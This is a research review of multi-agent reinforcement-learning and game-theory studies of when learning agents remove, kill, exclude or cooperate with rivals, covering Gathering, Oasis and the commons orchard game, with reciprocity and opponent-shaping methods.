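In a large group, an attacker loses less by killing a useful agent, just as it gains less from the food its victim would have eaten. An apple farmer that kills the only banana farmer loses all its trade. If it kills one of five, it loses about a fifth, and the other apple farmers bear the rest of the damage.

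Shared habits can protect a partner whose skills are common, because they may make that partner hard to replace. In the campfire world, all four agents had the same abilities, but each had learned to trade with a particular partner. When Garbus and Pollack kept the usual partners away from the fire, some of the remaining agents traded almost as much as before, some exchanged only half a unit, and many exchanged nothing. Fruit Market discouraged such ties, since each episode drew its ten players at random from a population of sixteen.

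### Joint tasks with a real option to kill

Few recent experiments give agents both a strong need for partners and a way to remove them. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes close, simulating a society of hunter-gatherers controlled by language models. Agents can collect plants safely or hunt animals that fight back, and hunting in a group raises the chance of success and spreads the risk. Agents can also rob each other of health points, or fight, which injures the victim but brings the attacker no health. An agent whose health reaches zero dies. Victims retaliate only if they choose to.

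Each agent has one of four moral types: it cares about itself only, its kin, those who share its concern for others, or everyone. Children inherit their parents' type. Across 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents fared badly, while those that cared about everyone or about fellow cooperators survived most consistently. Zhou and colleagues also report that selfish agents tended to eliminate one another.

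This supports the idea that killing potential partners is a losing strategy when agents benefit from hunting together. But the researchers assigned the agents' types in the prompt, so the agents did not learn them from reward. The experiment shows which dispositions survive, but not whether a selfish agent would learn to spare its partners. The agents could also talk, share food and care for their young, so joint hunting was one of several advantages cooperators had.

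*Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) presents a world better suited to testing learning agents. Its three agents are a miner, a forager and a warrior, and they need all three specialities to succeed. They can trade at any distance, injure each other with friendly fire and revive a dead teammate by going to it. To test whether mutual need prevents killing, researchers could train each specialist on its own reward and compare the results with a version in which every agent can do all three jobs. Revivals would provide a second measure, since an agent gives up time to reach a teammate it could have left dead.

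## Repeated interaction and the threat of retaliation

An agent may spare a rival that does nothing useful for it if the rival would retaliate later. In the reward balance, this is *L*, the expected loss from retaliation. *L* matters only if the two agents meet again, they give enough weight to future rewards, and the victim is still around to retaliate.

### When retaliation keeps the peace

Suppose that the same two players meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let the discount factor γ apply once per round. A player that always cooperates earns

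$$R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, T = 4, P = 1), the threshold discount factor is one third. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating earns 6 in total and defecting earns 5. At 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 4.25, so the threat does not deter defection.

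The threat is also weak if fighting forever is not much worse than peace. In the invented apple field with slow regrowth, two peaceful agents collected 250 apples each per episode, two attackers collected 235 each, and an agent that attacked a peaceful rival collected 360. If each episode counts as one round, the threat of permanent fighting deters an attack only when the discount factor from one episode to the next is at least 110/125, or 0.88. A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 per step is far below that threshold, because it gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of about 0.00004. Retaliation would have to come much sooner to deter such a learner.

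Players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A random ending avoids this problem. A game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round gives players the same incentives as an endless game with a discount factor of 0.9.

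The condition shows that peace can last, but it doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes the general result that almost any pattern of play can typically be an equilibrium when players care enough about the future. People do tend to respond to the threat of retaliation, though. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), volunteers played Prisoner's Dilemmas in which chance decided whether another round followed, and they behaved less opportunistically when more rounds were likely.

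### When nobody is left to retaliate

If defection kills the victim, the attacker never receives P. It gets T in the round of the attack and then *M*, whatever it earns per round alone. Killing the rival pays when

$$T + \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma} > \frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose that an agent alone earns 4 per round, against 3 in peace. If the attack itself also brings 4, killing pays at every discount factor, and the future offers no protection at all. If the fight is costly and the attacker earns only 1 in that round, killing pays only for agents with a discount factor above two thirds:

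| Discount factor | Keep the peace | Attack a rival that survives and retaliates forever | Kill the rival in a costly fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 | 37 |

A higher discount factor makes an agent more peaceful when its victim can retaliate and more aggressive when its victim can't.

This changes if the agent needs its rival. Suppose it would earn only 1 per round alone. Killing the rival then leaves it with the same payoff as provoking permanent retaliation, and peace holds whenever the discount factor is at least one third. The loss of the partner, *k*, now deters the agent from killing, as the threat of retaliation did before.

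Long time-outs come close to permanent removal because they delay the victim's retaliation. At a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1 percent. A longer time-out therefore increases the attacker's gain and weakens the threat of retaliation.

### Conflict models in which a longer future means more fighting

Economists have found the same reversal in models of war. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found that a conflict unfolding over time wasted more resources when players valued the future more. The waste also grew with the players' initial resources, how fast those resources could grow, and the effectiveness of conflict. Skaperdas's earlier model of weapons, in which strangers could stay unarmed, did not include a future that a victory could affect. In *Conflict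 without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed that two sides might go to war even if both understood the situation perfectly and had short-term reasons to settle. The rewards of winning compound because a side that gains an advantage today is likely to do better tomorrow.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) describes a simple model in which two sides compete for a prize in every period. They can divide it peacefully, but since neither can trust the other to disarm, both keep paying for arms. If they fight, they destroy part of that period's prize, and the loser drops out for good. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

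Let *z* be the value that a fight destroys and *a* the two sides' combined spending on arms per period. The fight destroys *z* once and saves *a* in every later period, which is worth γ*a*/(1 − γ). The two sides can make payments to each other, so they settle if peace leaves them better off in total. They fight when

$$\gamma > \frac{z}{a+z}$$

If arms cost each side 30 per period and a fight destroys 30, the threshold is 30/90, or one third. Peace fails here when the discount factor is above one third, whereas in the ordinary repeated game a discount factor above one third made peace possible.

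The effect is stronger when the sides choose how much to arm, because a more valuable future makes winning worth more. Suppose a fight destroys half of one period's prize, and the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two arsenals, with *m* measuring how effective weapons are. McBride and Skaperdas's formula then implies that the sides fight at discount factors above 0.44 when *m* is 1, and above 0.64 when *m* is 0.25. Less effective weapons make peace easier to sustain, but players who value the future highly enough still fight.

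McBride and Skaperdas tested the simpler version on 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. At the start of each match, both players chose whether to split 100 points per round or toss a coin for them, and that choice applied to the whole match. Splitting left each player 20 points per round after a deduction for "arms". If either player chose the coin, the winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

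| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from the coin | Choices for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities and found the opposite effect. His players could respond to each other in later rounds, but the loser in the coin experiment could not. The experiment shows that people will gamble on a lasting victory when the odds favour it. It is weaker evidence on whether they could keep the peace through threats, since the loser had no way to retaliate. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that a peaceful equilibrium may exist alongside the violent one if the loser can still punish the winner.

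Their model fits a world with permanent death better than it fits Gathering. A tagged agent in Gathering comes back as strong as before, so one successful attack gives no advantage in the next fight. The attacker also doesn't save on arms, since the beam is always available. In both settings, however, an attack requires a sacrifice first and brings its benefit later.

### Learners that value the future more

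In line with the conflict models, the learners that Leibo and colleagues trained with higher discount factors fired more in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack. In Gathering, this could be because the reward for tagging a rival is delayed.

This explanation can't apply to Wolfpack, where wolves can't remove each other. Something else must make wolves with a high discount factor less cooperative, and it might also account for part of the effect in Gathering. A higher discount factor may make it harder to learn to hunt with a partner, because the agent's estimates depend on more distant and less predictable rewards. Nobody seems to have tested this. A useful check would be to set the removal time in Gathering close to zero, so that an attack has no delayed reward, and see whether the discount factor still affects how often agents fire.

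Neither game refutes the repeated-game condition, because the agents could hardly have used the strategies it depends on. Their networks chose each action from the current view alone. An agent could not remember whether its rival had fired at it 50 steps earlier, so it could not retaliate for past attacks or reward past restraint.

### Why independent learners rarely find reciprocity

Memory alone is not enough to make agents cooperate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the prison sentences described earlier as payoffs. Each agent could base its choice on both players' previous moves. It was also given the exact effect of small policy changes on its return, so it didn't have to learn from noisy samples. Independent learners that started with random policies still usually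 ended in mutual defection, with each receiving about −2 per round.

A short calculation shows why. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, cooperating always reduces a player's own payoff by 1, and a partner's cooperation is always worth 3. Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability *u* after the player has cooperated and *v* after it has defected. Cooperating then pays only if

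$$3\gamma\,(u - v) > 1$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation earns a higher reward than defection only if the difference between *u* and *v* exceeds 0.37. If both probabilities are random, about one partner in five reciprocates that strongly, and only about one pair in 25 contains two such players. Most learners therefore find at first that defection earns a higher reward. As they defect more, their partners have less reason to cooperate.

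Meeting a strong reciprocator doesn't turn a learner into one. With such a partner, cooperating is the better choice after every possible round, so the learner does best by always cooperating. If the partner is a weak reciprocator, the learner does best by always defecting. In both cases, it gains nothing by basing its choice on what the partner just did. It has a reason to do that only if it meets different kinds of partners and has to work out which kind it is facing.

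*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) notes that an agent learns to cooperate when it trains against a fixed tit-for-tat player, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. In exceptional cases, learners that train only with each other also cooperate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) cites a result in which Q-learners that started with optimistic estimates of their rewards cooperated after training against themselves.

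### Training with uncertain friends

Baker's solution was to make agents unsure whose side the others were on. During training, an agent's reward included a share of the other agents' points, and the shares changed from one episode to the next. The method works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, divide the agents into random groups. A group may contain only one agent.
2. Within each group, draw a random weight for how much each agent cares about its own points and those of every other member. Scale the weights so that each agent's add up to 1.
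3. Show each agent a blurred version of these weights. The amount of blur differs between agents and between relationships, and each agent knows how unreliable its own information is.
4. Train the agents on the shared rewards.
5. Test them in the original game, where each agent cares only about its own points and knows it.

Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of R = 2, S = −2, T = 4 and P = 0. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to its partner's points and 1 − *w* to its own. If it defects against a cooperator, its training reward is 4(1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 4 − 6*w*, compared with 2 for cooperating. In a single round, it does better by cooperating if *w* is above one third, and the same threshold applies against a defector. Because the weights are random, some partners do better by cooperating and others by defecting. An agent that can't tell from its blurred information which kind it has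 met must watch what the partner does.

The game ended with probability 0.1 after each round, giving a discount factor of 0.9. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this game above a discount factor of 0.5, so a cooperative equilibrium existed even for selfish players. Agents trained only on their own points nevertheless learned to always defect. Agents trained with uncertain relationships learned to cooperate with each other in the original game, and did so sooner when the maximum uncertainty was higher. These agents defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation depended partly on the other player's behavior.

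Baker then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When both agents saw identical blurred information, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting against each other. When they had the same level of uncertainty but saw different errors, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity also never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and had no uncertainty. The original method gave each agent a 10 percent chance of playing as an earlier version of itself, and the results were much less stable without this variety.

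These results support the explanation for why independent learners fail. Each agent in the test game was selfish and had learned through an ordinary algorithm. The difference was that it had played with a variety of partners and had to identify them by their behaviour.

### Retaliation by witnesses

A dead victim can't retaliate, but others who saw the attack might. Baker looked for this kind of indirect reciprocity in groups of three, where two agents at a time played a Prisoner's Dilemma while all three could see the moves. In one test, an agent only watched until the last round, then played against one of the players it had seen. It defected much more often against a player that had always defected than against one that had always cooperated. Selfish agents did not learn to do this, nor did agents trained without uncertainty.

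A harder test required an agent to track two reputations at once. The agent first played with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play against a constant defector, and finally met both. In some runs it cooperated with the former partner up to 60 percent more than with the defector, but the results were far from perfect. Baker later found that reputations emerged much more reliably if some agents in training were rewarded when others did badly.

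Agents in this game could not kill each other, but the result suggests that permanently removing an agent need not reduce *L* to zero in a group. *L* would fall to zero only if no other agent saw the attack, or if the witnesses had nothing to gain by acting on what they saw.

### Two against one in Oasis

Reciprocity can also produce alliances that exclude other agents. In Baker's game Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent that isn't chosen back loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. A member of a pair can profit by switching to a new partner that chooses it back, because for one round it gets 2 points from the new pairing and 1 from the old partner, which is still choosing it. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with uncertain relationships formed pairs that often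 lasted nearly the whole episode, always leaving at least one of the five agents unpaired.

In Oasis, an agent that is left over can die. Three agents move around a simulated physical world with one food source. Each earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies. An agent has at most 20 health points and loses one per step. At each step it can eat, attack or do neither. An attack takes 5 health points from a nearby target. An agent that dies waits at the edge of the area for 100 steps before returning.

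The food supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 health points per step, enough for two agents but not three. If three healthy agents shared 2.4 points equally, each would lose 0.2 per step and they would all starve after about 100 steps. Two agents sharing the same food would each gain 0.2 per step. A lone attacker needs four steps to kill a healthy rival that isn't eating, while two attackers need only two steps.

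Selfish agents killed or starved each other without forming lasting alliances, and the deaths fell about equally on all three agents. Agents trained with Baker's method, which makes their relationships uncertain, died less often and earned more on average. But with the greatest uncertainty that Baker tried, up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. The other two had learned to share the food and mostly keep the third away from it.

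For the excluded agent, this cooperation may be worse than general fighting. Suppose deaths per episode fall from twelve, four for each agent, to eight. If one agent suffers 90 percent of those eight, it dies about seven times instead of four. The group's average reward and total deaths would both improve, but a measure of equality and each agent's own death count would reveal the harm.

In the reward balance, an ally in Oasis has a high *k* because it helps defend the food. The third agent has a high *b* because removing it leaves enough food for the other two. It can return and retaliate, but it then faces two opponents, so *L* is small. Repeated interaction therefore encourages the allies to stay loyal to each other but does very little to deter them from attacking the outsider.

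The result is preliminary. Agents trained in fixed teams of two and one controlled the food more consistently, which suggests that Baker's agents had not fully learned to work together. Training was also slow, at about 3.8 million episodes for every 1,000 rounds of updates. Because the food could not support all the agents, Oasis doesn't show whether the same agents would exclude a third agent if there were enough food for all.

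### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

Baker changed the partners that agents met in training. Another approach, called opponent shaping, changes the learning rule so that an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what its opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in a method called LOLA.

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy, $\theta_1$, to raise its return $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ against the opponent's current policy, $\theta_2$. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

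$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_2$ is the opponent's next learning step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that most increases the opponent's own return. That step depends on $\theta_1$. If the agent answers cooperation with cooperation, the opponent's next step is toward more cooperation, and LOLA includes this benefit in the agent's update.

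In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent also earned more than an ordinary learner when it played against one, so agents had a selfish reason to adopt the method.

LOLA has to know or estimate the opponent's policy, and it assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner. That assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, and *COLA* (2022) points out that each then behaves as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies opponent shaping to language models, divides later methods into two families. One family builds the opponent's learning step into the agent's own update, as LOLA does. The other lets an agent play through many of its opponent's updates and learn by trial and error how to influence them.

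Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Their agents remember enough consecutive episodes to see how a partner's behaviour changes as it learns. An ordinary learner usually updates its policy from a whole batch of games, so a single action has only a small effect on what it learns. Their method adds up these small effects across the batch, whereas earlier methods tended to lose them.

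*LOQA* (2024) and Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues, avoid simulating the opponent's learning step. Both assume that an opponent is more likely to choose actions that it expects to be rewarding, so an agent can influence it by changing which actions those are. Advantage Alignment does this by changing how an agent scores its own actions. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average choice in that situation. For two agents, the modified advantage at step *t* is

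$$A^{*}_{t} = A^{1}_{t} + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^{1}_{k}\right) A^{2}_{t}$$

where β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets records how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. If it is positive, agent 1 gets extra credit for actions that benefit agent 2. If it is negative, agent 1 gets extra credit for actions that hurt agent 2. The result in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma again resembled tit-for-tat. For larger groups, the method adds up the second term over all the other agents, a version that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes.

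### Cooperation between agents that work out whom they face

Recent work suggests that agents may not need a special learning rule to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose networks could use the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple player with random fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

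The agents learned to cooperate with each other, including those trained with a standard independent learning method. The agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the simple players, and also when they kept the simple players but told each agent whom it was facing. This closely matches Baker's finding that agents learned to reciprocate when they met varied partners and had to infer what kind each one was.

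Weis and colleagues traced the process in three stages:

1. Agents trained only against the simple players learned to identify a partner within a game and adjust to it.
2. A new agent trained against one of these adaptable agents learned to extort it. It cooperated just enough to make the other's cooperation worthwhile and kept the larger share of the reward.
3. Two extorters trained against each other each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

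Players who learn to cooperate this way first try to exploit each other, and they end up cooperating because neither can exploit a partner that refuses to cooperate. The partner must also stay in the game, as it does in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player has an action that removes the other.

Most evidence for opponent shaping has this limitation. Foerster and colleagues and Duque and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which agents can take each other's coins but not attack. Meulemans and colleagues obtained cooperation in a more complex world adapted from Melting Pot, and Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in that suite's shared orchard. The orchard results concern overharvesting, so they don't show whether shaping makes agents less likely to remove one another. Of the experiments described here, Oasis gives the clearest evidence about agents that can kill, and there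 the method led two agents to ally against the third.

An agent may gain more by killing its partner than by extorting it. With the payoffs used earlier, a partner earns at least 1 per round by always defecting. To make constant cooperation worth as much, an extorter must cooperate at least a third of the time, which leaves it with at most 3.67 per round. If it could earn 4 alone, it would do better to kill the partner, provided that it lost little in the fight compared with the future gain. If it would earn only 2 alone, it would do better to keep the partner alive, even if its attempts at extortion ended with both cooperating and earning 3 each.

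## Renewable resources: when removing harvesters pays

In Gathering, eating an apple doesn't stop the next one from growing, but fish stocks and pastures can collapse if users take too much and leave too little to reproduce. Everyone who depends on such a resource has an interest in keeping it alive, but that shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Perolat and colleagues put independent learners in a world of this kind, the learners eventually kept the resource alive by repeatedly knocking each other out of the game.

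### How the orchard grows back

In the commons game, twelve Q-learners collect apples worth one point each. At every step, the chance that an empty apple site grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The chance is 0 if there are none, 0.01 if there are one or two, 0.05 if there are three or four, and 0.1 if there are more. If the agents strip an area of apples, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. An agent can also fire a beam, five squares wide, that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps.

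An invented patch shows what this rule does. It has ten apple sites, all close enough to count as neighbours.

| Apples left in the patch | Chance of regrowth at each empty site | Apples regrown per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The patch is most productive when half of it is uneaten. Suppose each visiting agent picks an apple every five steps. Two agents take 0.4 apples per step, and the patch settles at about six apples, where regrowth matches the harvest. Three agents take 0.6 per step, which is more than the patch can produce. On average they strip it in about 36 steps, after eating about 21 apples in total, whereas two agents would have collected about 400 over the whole episode.

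The three agents could also share those 400 apples peacefully if each picked one every seven and a half steps. But if one agent went back to picking every five steps, its harvest would rise from 133 apples to 200. The patch would survive this, but it would collapse if a second agent did the same.

A lone agent has no such temptation, because it bears the whole loss when it eats too much. Perolat and colleagues found that a single learner on a small map came close to the best possible harvesting policy.

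### Three phases of learning

With twelve learners, training went through three phases. In the first, until about episode 900, the agents started by wandering at random and eating any apples they found. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, and the total harvest was close to its peak for the whole of training. The agents gained nothing from tagging each other and soon stopped, so peace (the average number of agents in play) rose.

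They also got better at finding dense clusters of apples, which ended the first phase. From about episode 900, the agents harvested so quickly that apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, they stripped the map of apples about 500 steps into an episode and collected less than half as many as when they acted at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned to tag a rival when apples were very scarce and take the apples it was about to eat. They then began doing this when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while the total harvest and sustainability (the average time at which agents collect their apples) rose until both slightly exceeded their original levels. By then, the apples lasted for the whole episode.

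### Why the orchard recovered as peace fell

Removals left fewer agents harvesting at any one time, and the orchard could support that smaller number. The agents had not learned to eat less. In the invented patch, if one of the three agents is always out of play, the other two take 0.4 apples per step and the patch survives. If the three take turns being out, each collects about 133 apples over the episode, minus whatever it loses by aiming. Without removals, each would collect about 7. Even the agents that are removed benefit, as long as removals are spread fairly evenly.

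This changes the reward balance. In Gathering, *b*, the attacker's extra reward per step while its rival is away, comes from apples the rival would have eaten. In the commons game, *b* also includes apples that would never have grown if the rival had eaten their neighbours. When a rival takes one of the last three apples in the invented patch, regrowth falls from 0.35 to 0.08 apples per step, so removing that rival in time saves far more than one apple.

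As a check, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the tagging action. Every agent was then in play at every step, so peace was perfect by definition, but the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. Final sustainability was considerably lower than with tagging. This is good evidence that the tagging beam, and not just longer training, caused much of the recovery.

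### Territories and walls

Removal can also turn part of a shared resource into private property. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to control a territory and keep the others out. It moved over less of the map than they did and collected more apples. Apples remained plentiful inside its territory, while the other eleven agents generally stripped the areas they could reach.

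The owner had the same incentive as the single learner on the small map. If it left an apple on a tree, it could expect to eat the apples that grew nearby, because nobody else could reach them. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also divided resources into territories, both in real fisheries and in laboratory games much like this one.

In the next experiment, all twelve agents had beams, but the map varied. Two maps had four walled regions with a single entrance each. A third map gave each region two more entrances, and a fourth had no interior walls. Rewards were more unequal where agents could easily exclude others. On the single-entrance maps, an agent that learned early how to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time.

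On the single-entrance map with four equally productive regions, the other agents eventually caught up with the early leader. On the other single-entrance map, one region's apples were planted closer together and so grew back faster, and the early leader stayed ahead for the rest of training. Early leaders had no lasting advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

### Tagging as the dominant choice

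Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram after 3,000 episodes of training. It showed that a policy that tags earned more than one that doesn't, whatever the other players did. Removing rivals by tagging them was therefore dominant among the policies tested, and the only equilibrium had all twelve agents tagging.

Among these policies, the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so some tagging was better for the group than none. Starting from that mix, each non-tagger could earn more by becoming a tagger, but the average return fell if they all did.

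A player's choice also affected the others' returns, and the effect changed during training. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger reduced everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, if there were already more than five non-taggers, the same replacement helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. This is probably because the remaining taggers had fewer taggers competing for their territories, while the non-taggers had to share the unguarded areas with one more harvester.

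The peaceful policies in this comparison had probably not learned restraint. In the single-tagger experiment, at least, the agents without beams usually harvested everything they could reach. Tagging may therefore have outperformed only peaceful overharvesting, and it is unclear how it would compare with a policy that neither tags nor eats the last apples.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) partly fills this gap with a two-player version of the game. Here, cooperators don't stun each other and sometimes wait for apples to grow back. Defectors stun their rival and harvest everything. The average rewards per step were:

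| Reward to | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Defector | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Defecting is strictly dominant in this game too, although the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from stunning and how much from greedy harvesting. When both players defect, they stop the apples from growing back and earn very little, so removing rivals doesn't save an orchard if the agents still in play eat fast enough.

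The table also fails the third condition for a social dilemma given earlier, that taking turns at exploitation must not beat steady cooperation. A defector and its victim together earn 0.89 per step, while two cooperators together earn 0.60. If the players took turns as the defector and kept earning these averages, each would get about 0.45 per step, roughly 50% more than the 0.30 each earns when both cooperate. In both the two-player and the twelve-player game, the highest total comes from an outcome in which some agents spend time knocked out.

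### What shared dependence does

These results suggest that depending on the same resource is not enough to make agents cooperate. All twelve learners needed the orchard, but none needed another harvester the way a wolf in Wolfpack needs its partner, so a harvester's value as a partner, *k*, is 0. The gain from removing a harvester, *b*, is larger than in a world where food grows back on a timer, because each harvester eats apples now and also reduces the number that will grow later.

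The agents' common interest in the orchard also doesn't give any one of them a strong reason to leave apples unpicked. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole point, while all twelve share the loss from slower regrowth. If it leaves the apple, another agent may eat it. An agent that guards a territory avoids this problem by keeping out the others that would eat the apples it leaves.

People sometimes manage shared resources peacefully, and Perolat and colleagues note that they can bargain, build agreement and appeal to officials. The learning agents in their experiment had a weapon but could do none of these things. The experiment therefore shows how a shared resource affects the incentives of such agents, but it doesn't show that shared resources lead to conflict when agents can negotiate and enforce limits.

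### Later learners that did not recover

The third phase is less dependable than the first two. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten independent Q-learners in a version of the game with a time-out beam. In the basic setting, the average harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50. Average collection time fell from about step 480 to step 260. The agents had not recovered after 10,000 episodes, far more than Perolat and colleagues' agents needed to begin recovering.

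These agents were still removing each other, since peace was lower than in the other versions Wu tried. It is unclear why the removals did not save the orchard. The removal time may have been too short, but Wu doesn't report it. The agents also saw only five squares in each direction. Those of Perolat and colleagues saw twenty squares ahead, which would have made it easier to guard a territory.

Seven learners also failed to recover in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which used the Melting Pot version of the game and a different learning algorithm. By the end of training, the agents quickly ate all the apples, after which no more could grow.

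Together, the later studies support the finding that selfish learners overharvest. They give much less support to the idea that these learners will preserve the resource by fighting, so a group could fight and still run out of apples.

### Fewer agents

Taking away the beam in the commons game stops agents from gaining by removing each other, but it doesn't stop them from destroying the orchard. An environment that prevents both must either supply enough apples for everyone or give each agent a reason to leave some uneaten.

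Reducing the number of agents can increase the total harvest. Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added others until there were seven. The total harvest was highest with one agent, stayed good with two to four, and collapsed with five to seven. As agents are added, each one bears a smaller share of the damage it does, so it has less reason to hold back. They measured rewards but not aggression, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the smaller groups were also more peaceful.

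The invented patch suggests that a small increase in population can make removal useful. Two agents can each pick an apple every five steps indefinitely, so neither gains by removing the other. With three, the patch collapses unless one of them is usually absent, so removal can become necessary to keep it alive.

Willis and colleagues found that a group could have too many harvesters even when its members divided all rewards equally. In a group of seven, each agent would have earned more if one had followed the policy learned by a single agent while the other six stood in a corner. If a designer judges such an environment only by its total harvest, eliminating most of the population could look like an improvement.

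### Faster regrowth

The growth rate matters for the same reason. If every chance of regrowth in the invented patch doubled, three agents could each pick an apple every five steps, and the patch would settle at seven apples. No agent would then gain by removing a peaceful rival, because each would already be eating as fast as it could.

In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues used much slower regrowth. The chance that an apple regrows is 0.001 with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.025 with three or more. At these rates, the invented patch never produces more than 0.175 apples per step, so even one agent picking an apple every five steps would strip it. Removing rivals would no longer be enough, because the survivor would also have to slow down.

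That fits what happened on their open map, where one selfishly trained agent was enough to ruin the harvest for everyone. The selfish agent typically ate the last apple in a patch, while the others had learned to leave more apples and often waited for new ones to grow. But the study used only one regrowth rule, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from slow growth.

Studies disagree about whether an agent always does better by harvesting greedily. In *SocialJax*, an agent did better by harvesting with restraint when all the others did too, whereas Willis and colleagues found that overharvesting was better whatever the others did. The two studies trained their cooperative agents differently, which might explain the disagreement. Both compared greedy with restrained harvesting, so neither contradicts the finding that tagging was dominant.

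Guo and colleagues varied the growth rule and the map layout in *OpenSocialJax*, where an apple's colour and ripeness affect how quickly its site recovers. None of their teams of five language-model agents kept the orchard alive for a full trial of 400 steps, which suggests that changing the details of the rule doesn't prevent collapse. But sites always recovered faster when more apples remained nearby, and an emptied site could not recover once its neighbours were gone, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if stripped patches could recover.

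If stripped patches regrew on a timer, the game would be more like Gathering. Agents could no longer destroy the apple supply, but they would still gain by removing rivals when apples were scarce.

### Maps with separate rooms

*SocialJax* also gives some evidence on walls. Its agents received part of their reward from apples eaten by others, and Guo and colleagues varied the weight of another agent's apple relative to an agent's own. A weight of 0 makes agents entirely selfish, and a weight of 1 makes them value everyone's apples equally. The average returns on three maps were:

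| Weight of another agent's apple | Open map | Two rooms, one entrance each | Two rooms, two entrances each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Selfish agents did badly on every map, so walls alone didn't make them harvest sustainably. But a small concern for others helped far more on the maps with rooms than on the open map. With that concern weighted at 0.25, returns on the map with one entrance per room were more than 2.5 times those of selfish agents, while returns on the open map barely changed.

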